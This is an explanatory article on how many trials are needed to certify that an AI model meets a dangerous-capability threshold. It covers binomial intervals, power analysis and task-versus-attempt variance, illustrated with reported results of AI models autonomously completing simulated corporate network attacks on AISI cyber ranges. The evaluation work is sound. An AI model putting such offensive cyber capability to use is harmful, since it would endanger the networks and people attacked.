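# How many trials it takes to certify that an AI model meets a capability threshold

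## What it takes to certify a capability threshold

A capability threshold is the level of performance at which developers or public institutes treat an AI model as having some capability, usually a dangerous one such as carrying out a cyberattack without help. They run the model on test tasks and compare its results with the threshold to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Many of these tasks are long, and each attempt takes money and staff time, so evaluators may make only a handful of attempts. Certifying a threshold means stating whether the model is above or below it, using a procedure that is seldom wrong. There is no single answer to how many attempts such a procedure needs.

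Thresholds usually start out as descriptions in words. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind defines the level of capability at which misuse could occur, then maps it to a measurable score on a suite of tasks. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give a cyber example from their work at the security company Pattern Labs. In it, a model crosses the threshold if it writes malicious code that spreads through a network and that standard security products would miss "with high probability". They also want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, to avoid arguments once the results are in.

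An evaluator cannot test for "high probability" until someone defines it as a number. Suppose the number is 50%, so a model counts as having the capability if it succeeds in more than half of its attempts. Suppose also that the model's true success rate is 70%, although nobody knows this.

### From a score to a success rate

A trial, or run, is one attempt by a model at one task, which the evaluator scores as a success or a failure. The success rate is the long-run probability that a trial succeeds, and a finite number of trials can only estimate it. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Outputs vary even when evaluators set the sampling randomness to zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,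 a group of government AI bodies. One cause is how a provider batches requests.

For a model with a true success rate of 70%, seven is the most likely number of successes in ten trials, but its probability is only 27%, and in 15% of ten-trial evaluations the model succeeds five times or fewer. A model with a true rate of 50% succeeds seven times or more in 17% of evaluations, so seven out of ten would not be unusual for either model.

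A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range computed from the data. Its coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the range contains the true rate. For seven successes in ten trials, the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%, with the threshold well inside it. The common textbook formula (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gives 42% to 98%, but calling this a 95% interval is misleading with so few trials. For a model with a true success rate of 70%, the formula's range contains that rate in only 84% of ten-trial evaluations, compared with 99% for the exact method.

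Running more trials reduces only random error. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it. They say most evaluators tacitly rely on classical test theory, a psychometric model in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. But a language model's results also shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. If an evaluator wants to know what a model can do at its best, a thousand trials with a prompt that hurts its performance will give a precise estimate that is too low.

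Elicitation, the search for good prompts and settings, also uses up tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final evaluation. With 50 tasks, that would leave 10 to 15.

### Ruling in, ruling out, and doing neither

Evaluators rule a capability in when they certify that the model is above the threshold, and rule it out when they certify that the model is below. A certification is false when its claim is untrue. For one fixed claim, statisticians call the probability of a false certification the type I error rate. They usually compute it for a model exactly at the threshold, because a model further on the wrong side is even less likely to be certified.

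If an evaluator certifies a model whenever at least eight of ten trials succeed, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% is certified 5.5% of the time. Requiring nine successes lowers that figure to 1.1%, but it also lowers power, the probability of certifying a model when the claim is true by a stated margin. A model with a true success rate of 70% gets at least eight successes in 38% of evaluations and at least nine in only 15%.

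Under the stricter rule, about 85 in 100 evaluations of a model well above the threshold end without a rule-in certificate. Reading those as rule-outs would be a serious mistake, because a model can be far above 50% even when an evaluation fails to show that it is above 50%. An evaluator with ten trials should expect to be undecided much of the time.

The damage from a false certificate depends on how people use it, but for dangerous capabilities a false rule-out is normally worse than a false rule-in. Shah and colleagues describe "inability" safety cases, in which a developer argues from test results that a model lacks the capability to cause harm and so needs no mitigations. If the argument is wrong, a dangerous model is released without them. A false rule-in leads to needless restrictions on a harmless model. Gekker and colleagues consider the lost benefits serious, and add that over-strict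 tests may lose people's trust by the time a real danger appears. Still, a developer can run more trials and lift a restriction, whereas a released model may already have caused harm.

The ranking of the two errors reverses when the capability is wanted. For a company that plans to let a model patch its servers unsupervised, a false rule-in (concluding that the model meets the threshold when it doesn't) is worse than a false rule-out. This is a reason to set the tolerated error separately for each verdict instead of using 5% for both.

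### Four inputs to a sample size

Besides the threshold, calculating the number of trials requires an exact claim, a tolerated rate of false certification, the margin the test must detect, and the desired statistical power.

The claim includes whether the model is above or below the threshold and what counts as success. Evaluators sometimes give a model several attempts and count the task as solved if any of them works, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 70% of single attempts has a pass@3 of 97%. If the evaluator scores the majority result of three attempts instead, the model's score is 78%. A 50% threshold therefore requires a different level of ability under each measure.

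Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives conventional values of 5% for the tolerated error rate and 80% for the power. An evaluator ruling out a dangerous capability may well want stricter values.

The margin is the input people most easily forget. A model with a true rate of 50.1% is above a 50% threshold, but distinguishing it from a model at exactly 50% would take about 1.5 million trials at the conventional values. The evaluator has to specify how far above the threshold a model must be before not certifying it counts as an error.

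For a rule-in on a single task, with independent trials, a standard approximation combines the four:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the threshold and $p_1$ is the threshold plus the margin. The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ come from the normal distribution and are set by the tolerated error rate and the power. They are 1.645 for a 5% error rate and 0.842 for 80% power. With a threshold of 50% and a model at 70%, the formula gives about 37 trials. Cutting the tolerated error to 1% alone raises this to about 60, and increasing the power to 95% alone raises it to about 63. Halving the margin to ten percentage points alone raises it to about 153, because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

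### One task, a fixed bank, or a family of tasks

Most evaluations use several tasks, which makes "the success rate" ambiguous. It may mean the rate on one task, the average over a fixed bank of tasks, or the average over the wider family of tasks that the bank was drawn from. A sample large enough to estimate the average over the bank can be much too small to estimate the average over the family.

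*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the average over a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is the average over the larger population of similar questions. Within-task variance, the run-to-run spread on one task, adds uncertainty to estimates of both. Between-task variance, the spread of success rates across tasks, adds uncertainty only to estimates of generalized accuracy, because a different draw of tasks would have given a different average.

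With $T$ tasks, $k$ trials on each, within-task variance $W$ and between-task variance $B$, the squared standard error of the average is

$$\text{fixed bank: } \frac{W}{Tk} \qquad\qquad \text{wider family: } \frac{B}{T}+\frac{W}{Tk}$$

Two imaginary models, both with an average success rate of 70%, show how much this matters. The first succeeds 70% of the time on every task, so ten trials on each of ten tasks give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for both the bank average and the family average. The second always solves 70% of the tasks in the family and never solves the rest. One trial per task gives its bank average exactly, but with ten tasks its family average still has a standard error of 14.5 points, which can be reduced only by adding tasks.

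Real benchmarks show milder versions of both patterns. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of questions, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". The models were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question on the penguin group, but their performance varied more from question to question. The choice of target can also change a verdict, since some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each question's difficulty, to narrow the intervals for the family. This method usually needs less data for the same precision but relies on more assumptions.

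People who worry about a dangerous capability generally care about a whole family of tasks. For example, a claim that a model can break into corporate networks is about many networks. Trials on a single test network, however many are run, can't measure how much the model's success rate varies between networks.

### Prior and posterior

The error rates above describe how a procedure performs over many repetitions. Bayesian statisticians instead describe uncertainty about the success rate $p$ with a probability distribution, called the prior before the new trials and the posterior after them. For trials that succeed or fail, the convenient choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, because updating it only requires counting successes and failures. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior.

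Under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible. Seven successes and three failures give a Beta(8, 4) posterior, which has a mean of 67% and puts about 89% probability on a rate above 50%.

The 89% is a posterior probability about this model, given these ten results and the prior, so it does not imply an 11% rate of false certification. That rate, the type I error rate, depends on the evaluator's rule and is calculated for a model at the threshold. An evaluator who certifies at a posterior probability of 88% or more would accept seven successes in ten, and so would certify a model at exactly 50% in 17% of evaluations. If the evaluator requires 95% instead, eight successes are necessary, and the false certification rate drops to the 5.5% computed above.

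A Beta(a, b) prior carries about as much weight as a + b trials, so the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), counts for two. A prior built from an older model's results may count for dozens, which reduces the number of new trials needed if the new model resembles the old one but biases the verdict if it doesn't.

### What official guidance asks for

Officials use the terms "sample size" and "power" but haven't attached numbers to them. The most detailed commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that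 the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for uncertainty. In statistical terms, saying that the model has not reached a tier is a rule-out claim.

Signatories to the Code also commit to evaluations with "internal validity". The glossary gives examples of how to show it, including "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power, but sets no minimum for any of them. The drafters were more specific about time, and consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

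Under the Code, developers may skip independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the model's scores on light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Checking this takes more data than the wording suggests. For two models with success rates near 70%, bringing the standard error of the difference down to one percentage point takes about 4,200 independent trials per model.

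In its summary of the February report, NIST urges evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions, but it doesn't specify a minimum sample size or required statistical power. NIST had opened a separate draft of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment in January 2026. The Australian government's *Adapt test strategies and practices for AI systems* warns that a single run of a test case may not be enough to determine success or failure.

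The International Network, which drew on the NIST draft, comes closest to a requirement. It tells evaluators to use power analysis "where possible" to choose the number of items, to run several trials per item, and to report uncertainty with the results. It sets no minimum either, and accepts that evaluators will balance statistical power against budget. Its guide covers automated tests of models but not tests of AI agents that use tools over long tasks, though the Network thinks many of the practices apply to agents too.

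## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

There is no official minimum, so evaluators choose the number of runs themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually gives each model ten runs on its longest cyberattack simulations, which it calls ranges. The best known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as having about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

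Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

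These rates apply to one network under particular conditions. AISI told the model to attack and limited each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI expects larger token budgets to raise the scores.

Each run is one trial, and it succeeds only if the model finishes all 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April, so some of its failed runs made real progress that the count of successes doesn't reflect. But the steps in ten runs can't be treated as 320 separate trials, because a model that gets stuck at one step never reaches the later ones.

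AISI's charts of average progress include a shaded band from the worst run to the best. The band shows the range of the completed runs and is not a confidence interval. An eleventh run would have up to a 2 in 11 chance, or 18%, of falling outside it.

### Exact intervals for three and six successes

If the runs are independent and the model's success rate is $p$ in each of them, the number of successes in ten runs follows the binomial distribution:

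$$P(k \text{ successes}) = \binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

The Clopper-Pearson method uses these probabilities directly. To find the lower end of a 95% interval for 3 of 10, one looks for the success rate $L$ at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of finishing three times or more. The upper end is the rate $U$ at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of finishing three times or fewer:

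$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}L^k(1-L)^{10-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}U^k(1-U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

Solving the two equations numerically gives an interval from about 7% to 65%. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, the same method gives about 26% to 88%.

Both intervals contain the running example's 50% threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed six or more times in 38% of ten-run evaluations, so 6 of 10 is not enough evidence that a model meets the threshold. It would succeed three or fewer times in 17% of evaluations, so 3 of 10 is not enough evidence that a model falls below it.

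The counts do support claims about lower rates. An evaluator who only wants to show that a rate is above some figure can put the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end of the interval. The lower limit is then about 9% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 30% for 6 in 10.

One success is enough to show that a model can finish the range at all, provided that the run was genuine and the scoring correct. AISI drew this kind of conclusion in April, when it judged that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

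For some threats that is the claim that matters, because an attacker who can try again doesn't need a model that succeeds half the time. The interval for 3 successes in 10 runs starts at 6.7%, and even at that success rate, ten runs would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Retrying may be harder on real networks, since a failed attempt can alert the defenders, but a 50% threshold for single runs could still be too high for a capability this dangerous.

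### Six successes against three

The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the older one, but 20 runs are too few to establish that it was better. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both checkpoints had the same success rate. Given nine successes in the 20 runs, a gap of three or more in either direction would occur 37% of the time. Detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60% would take about 42 runs of each checkpoint, with a two-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power.

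A Bayesian comparison sounds more favourable. With a flat prior on each checkpoint's success rate, the posterior probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate is about 90%. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but it would not satisfy an evaluator who required 95%, and the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

AISI also tested the newer checkpoint on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the older one had not been able to complete. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. This evidence is weak on its own too. If the older checkpoint had failed all of ten attempts there, a gap at least that large in either direction would still arise by chance 21% of the time. But both results favor the newer checkpoint, which makes an improvement more likely than either result would alone.

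The equal scores of GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint are also weak evidence that the two models are equally capable, because each model's interval runs from 7% to 65%. AISI warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, and its July comparison of open and closed models treats results from the ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. More runs on The Last Ones would not solve that problem, because they would not show how performance varies across tasks.

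### How many runs the running example needs

An evaluator planning a fixed number of runs has to choose a cutoff for the observed success rate. The cutoff must be far enough above the threshold $p_0$ that a model at the threshold rarely reaches it. It must also be far enough below the true rate $p_1$ of a capable model that such a model usually does reach it. In the normal approximation, the smallest sample is the one where both conditions lead to the same cutoff:

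$$p_0+z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = p_1-z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the sample-size formula from the previous section. For the running example, $n$ is 36.5, which rounds up to the 37 runs given there.

The normal distribution only approximates the number of successes, which has to be a whole number. The next table compares the sample sizes it gives with the smallest ones that meet both targets under the binomial distribution. All rows use a 50% threshold, 5% false certification and 80% power.

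| True success rate | Runs, normal approximation | Runs, exact | Successes needed in the exact design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 620 | 331 |
| 60% | 153 | 158 | 90 |
| 70% | 37 | 37 | 24 |
| 80% | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 7 |

With 37 runs, the evaluator certifies the model if at least 24 succeed. A model at exactly 50% passes this test 4.9% of the time, and a model at 70% passes it 81% of the time. Adding a 38th run would reduce power to 77%, because the evaluator would have to require 25 successes to keep false certification below 5%. Anyone choosing a small sample should therefore check the exact probabilities instead of relying on the formula.

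Ten runs are enough only if the model is far above the threshold. Keeping the chance of false certification below 5% requires nine successes. A model with a true success rate of 90% reaches nine in 74% of evaluations, but the model in the running example does so in only 15%.

According to AISI, a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, 37 runs would cost about $3,100, and the 617 runs needed if the true rate is 55% would cost about $52,000. These figures leave out staff time and the servers that host the range.

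Runs on harder ranges cost more. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences than The Last Ones. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. For GPT-6 Astra, 37 runs at those medians would cost about $16,000 and take 66 days if done one after another. The evaluator would need to run several copies of the range in parallel to finish within the 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice's drafters mention.

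### When every run succeeds

The calculation is much simpler for a perfect record. A model with success rate $p_0$ succeeds in all $n$ runs with probability $p_0^n$. An evaluator who certifies only perfect records therefore keeps false certification at or below 5% by choosing $n$ so that

$$p_0^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_0}$$

Five successes in five runs certify a success rate above 50%, because a model with a rate of exactly 50% has a 3.1% chance of succeeding in all five. Certifying a rate above 80% takes 14 successes in 14 runs, and certifying a rate above 90% takes 29 in 29.

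Using five runs instead of 37 gives the test low power. The model in the running example succeeds five times in a row with probability $0.7^5$, or 17%, so the test would fail to certify it 83% of the time, even though it is well above the threshold. The five-run test reaches 80% power only for models with a true rate of about 96% or higher. Stricter thresholds have the same problem. A model with a true rate of 90% gets 14 of 14 only 23% of the time, and a model at 95% gets 29 of 29 about as rarely.

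An evaluator also has to set the number of runs in advance. If the evaluator plans five runs, sees a failure and then adds more until the results look good, the error rate rises. Rules for stopping early need their own error-rate calculation.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the harder range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Each record is enough to certify a success rate above 75% on this range, but not above 80%, because a model with a success rate of exactly 80% would have a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row and a 9% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row.

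GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Leaving it out is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with how well the model was doing, but with so few runs the decision noticeably changes the result. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is above 76%. If the interrupted run counts as a failure, making it 11 of 12, that bound drops to 66%. An evaluator can avoid arguments by deciding before the test which faults void a run.

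The gap between the two generations is far clearer than the gap between the Mythos checkpoints. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had only five runs, all failures, against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes. If both models had the same success rate, the probability that all 12 successes would come from the newer one is about 1 in 6,200. A few runs can be enough to distinguish two models when the difference between them is this large.

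Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. The success rates therefore measure performance on an easier task than AISI intended, and more runs would not have corrected this.

### Why the usual error bar fails

Many evaluators report a score with the textbook error bar from the previous section:

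$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With 10 successes in 10 runs, $1-\hat p$ is zero, so the error bar has no width and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 0 of 10, it runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, ten runs would have established the success rate with certainty. This happens because the formula uses the variation in the sample to estimate how much results vary, so it gives an error of zero whenever all the results are the same.

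Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use this formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. They found zero-width error bars in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-question mathematics contest. Other error bars extended below 0% or above 100%.

To measure how often the formula fails, they simulated evaluations of models whose true success rates they knew. In each experiment they drew 100 true rates and generated 200 evaluations per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then computed several kinds of interval for each evaluation and checked whether the true rate was inside. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed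 results, were also too narrow. The bootstrap has the same weakness with perfect records, because resampling ten successes can only produce ten successes.

Perfect and zero scores account for a large part of the shortfall. In the basic experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes every possible score equally likely. With ten questions there are 11 possible scores, and the textbook interval has zero width at two of them, 0 and 10, so it misses the true rate in at least 2 of 11 evaluations, or 18%. Misses at the other scores bring its average coverage down to about 77%. With 100 questions, only 2 of 101 possible scores cause this problem.

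They recommend using the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior instead. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate rather than the observed one. If a model succeeds in 10 of 10 runs, for example, the interval includes 80%, because a model with that success rate could plausibly produce the same result. The Bayesian interval contains the middle 95% of the posterior distribution. The next table compares the methods for ten runs.

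| Successes in 10 runs | Textbook | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

The top row also shows why ten failures are weak evidence of safety, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its runs could still fail ten times in a row.

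Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. That is good advice for describing a model's performance, but the extra width is useful for issuing certificates because it keeps Clopper-Pearson's coverage at 95% or more for every possible success rate. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall short at particular rates. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 10 attempts and an evaluator uses the lower end of the Wilson interval, 72%, as its certified minimum success rate. A model with exactly that rate would succeed in all 10 attempts 3.9% of the time, although each end of a 95% interval should allow only 2.5%. An evaluator who has promised a maximum rate of false certification should therefore use Clopper-Pearson.

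Bayesian intervals depend on the choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by drawing the true rates from narrower distributions than their flat prior assumed. The intervals became too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. An interval that is too wide leaves the evaluator undecided more often, which is usually less harmful than wrongly certifying a model.

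Their simulations also covered questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model may do well on one group and badly on another, so results within a group are not independent. The exact and Wilson intervals both assume independence, and with small samples they no longer reached their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model that estimates how much success rates differ between groups reached its stated coverage at every sample size. Evaluators who pool runs from several ranges have the same problem.

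## Repeated coding runs: how many tasks, how many attempts

An evaluator with more than one task has to divide the budget between adding tasks and repeating attempts at the same ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much repeated attempts differ, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, an AI agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project, and automated tests check the fix.

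An agent here is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and read the results. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds and tested each pair at two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of twelve setups. Each setup went through the benchmark's 500 tasks ten times, attempting each task once per pass. Below, a "run" is a single attempt at one task, and a "sweep" is a full pass through all 500.

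The best and worst of a setup's ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, Qwen3-32B with the scaffold R2E-Gym solved 21.4% to 26.4% of the tasks, depending on the sweep. The standard deviation between sweeps ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Most papers on coding agents report a single sweep, so a claimed improvement of two or three points may be luck.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise, and it made some agents worse. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with the researchers' own scaffold, nano-agent. With that scaffold, two of its runs on the same task typically differed by the fifth token at the usual temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced identical text for 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in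 the other. The first run searched one file and patched the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences. That is plausible, but they did not vary task length. Pass/fail scoring also limits the effect, because the variance of a single result cannot exceed 0.25.

In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that many of the benchmark problems models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions, and the research institute Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed. Such faults make the scores a poor measure of coding ability, but they can't explain why one agent gets different scores on the same tasks. If a test rejects every correct solution, the agent fails it in every sweep, so the test adds nothing to the spread in scores.

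To find how many sweeps a comparison of two agents needs, the researchers used a standard formula:

$$m \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of sweeps per agent, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between sweeps and $\Delta$ the difference to detect. The next table gives their results for a two-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, using the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed.

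| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 sweeps | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Thirty-six sweeps of the 500 tasks come to 18,000 attempts per agent. Even that many would only establish which agent is better on these particular tasks, because $\sigma$ measures how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same tasks.

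### When more attempts stop helping

When a claim covers the wider family of tasks, the squared standard error is $B/T+W/(Tk)$, where $T$ is the number of tasks, $k$ is the number of attempts at each, $B$ is the between-task variance and $W$ is the within-task variance. Extra attempts at each task shrink only the second term. If the claim covers only the tasks in a fixed bank, the first term drops out.

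For pass/fail results, the within-task and between-task variances add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average success rate, so either can be calculated from the other. Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between sweeps. Its within-task variance is therefore about $500 \times 0.011^2 = 0.06$, which leaves about 0.17 between tasks. Running ten sweeps instead of one cuts the standard error for the fixed bank from 1.1 points to 0.3. If the 500 tasks are treated as a random draw from a wider family, the standard error for that family falls only from 2.2 points to 1.9, and further sweeps would barely lower it.

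The split differs a lot between agents. By the same calculation, within-task variance makes up about 18% to 93% of the total across the twelve setups, though ten sweeps give only a rough figure for each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if its success rate were 50% on every mixed task, which would make the within-task variance as large as possible, about two-thirds of the total variance would lie between tasks.

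Suppose the model in the running example has that two-to-one split. Its average success rate is 70%, so $B$ is 0.14 and $W$ is 0.07. The next table compares different ways of arranging 100 runs.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error, these tasks only | Standard error, wider family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 2 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 12.1 |
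| 5 | 20 | 2.6 | 16.9 |

With ten tasks, going from 10 attempts per task to 100 lowers the standard error for the family from 12.1 points to 11.9, and further attempts cannot bring it below 11.8.

The same limit applies to certification. With one attempt at each of 37 randomly drawn tasks, every result is an independent pass or fail with an overall probability of 70%, so the 37-run design for a single task still works. If a model at the threshold has the same two-to-one split, the normal approximation gives 31 tasks with two attempts each (62 runs in total), 27 with five (135 runs) and 26 with ten (260 runs). With fewer than 25 tasks, the evaluator can't certify the model at these error rates, however many times the model attempts each one.

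For a fixed bank, the approximation gives only about 13 runs in total, spread evenly over the tasks. But the evaluator would have to know beforehand that the within-task variance is small. An evaluator who doesn't know this can still safely plan on 37 runs, because differences in difficulty can only make the bank's average less variable than the average of as many runs on a single task with the same success rate.

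Repeating attempts makes sense when tasks are expensive to build. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this kind of choice. If a new task costs $c_T$ and a run costs $c_R$, the cheapest design for a given precision uses about

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_T}{c_R}}$$

attempts per task. With the split above, that is five attempts if a new task costs as much as 50 runs, and one if it costs no more than two.

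Repeated attempts help more when most of the variance lies within tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a model whose success rates across tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes its within-task variance twice its between-task variance. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

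Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Suppose that on a true/false test, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it was more likely to give at the higher temperature. It will then always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. The within-task variance disappears, but in the evenly spread example the between-task variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts cannot reduce it.

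Repeating a question doesn't correct for unlucky wording either. As Jo and Wilson point out, benchmark designers usually write only one version of each question, so an evaluator could use some of the repeats to test rephrased versions instead.

### Related tasks

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent draws. Clusters of related tasks, such as several faults in one software project, violate that assumption. Miller adjusts for this by adding up how results vary together within each cluster:

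$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j (s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is the score on task $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the cross terms average to zero and only the ordinary standard error remains. If scores are identical within each cluster, every cluster counts as one observation.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The usual formula had therefore overstated the effective number of independent observations about ninefold. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

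When planning a test with clusters of equal size $m$, an evaluator can multiply the number of tasks by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the running example needs 81 tasks instead of 37, or 85 when rounded up to 17 whole clusters. With only a handful of clusters, Miller's formula can give intervals that are too narrow.

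### Comparing with an earlier model

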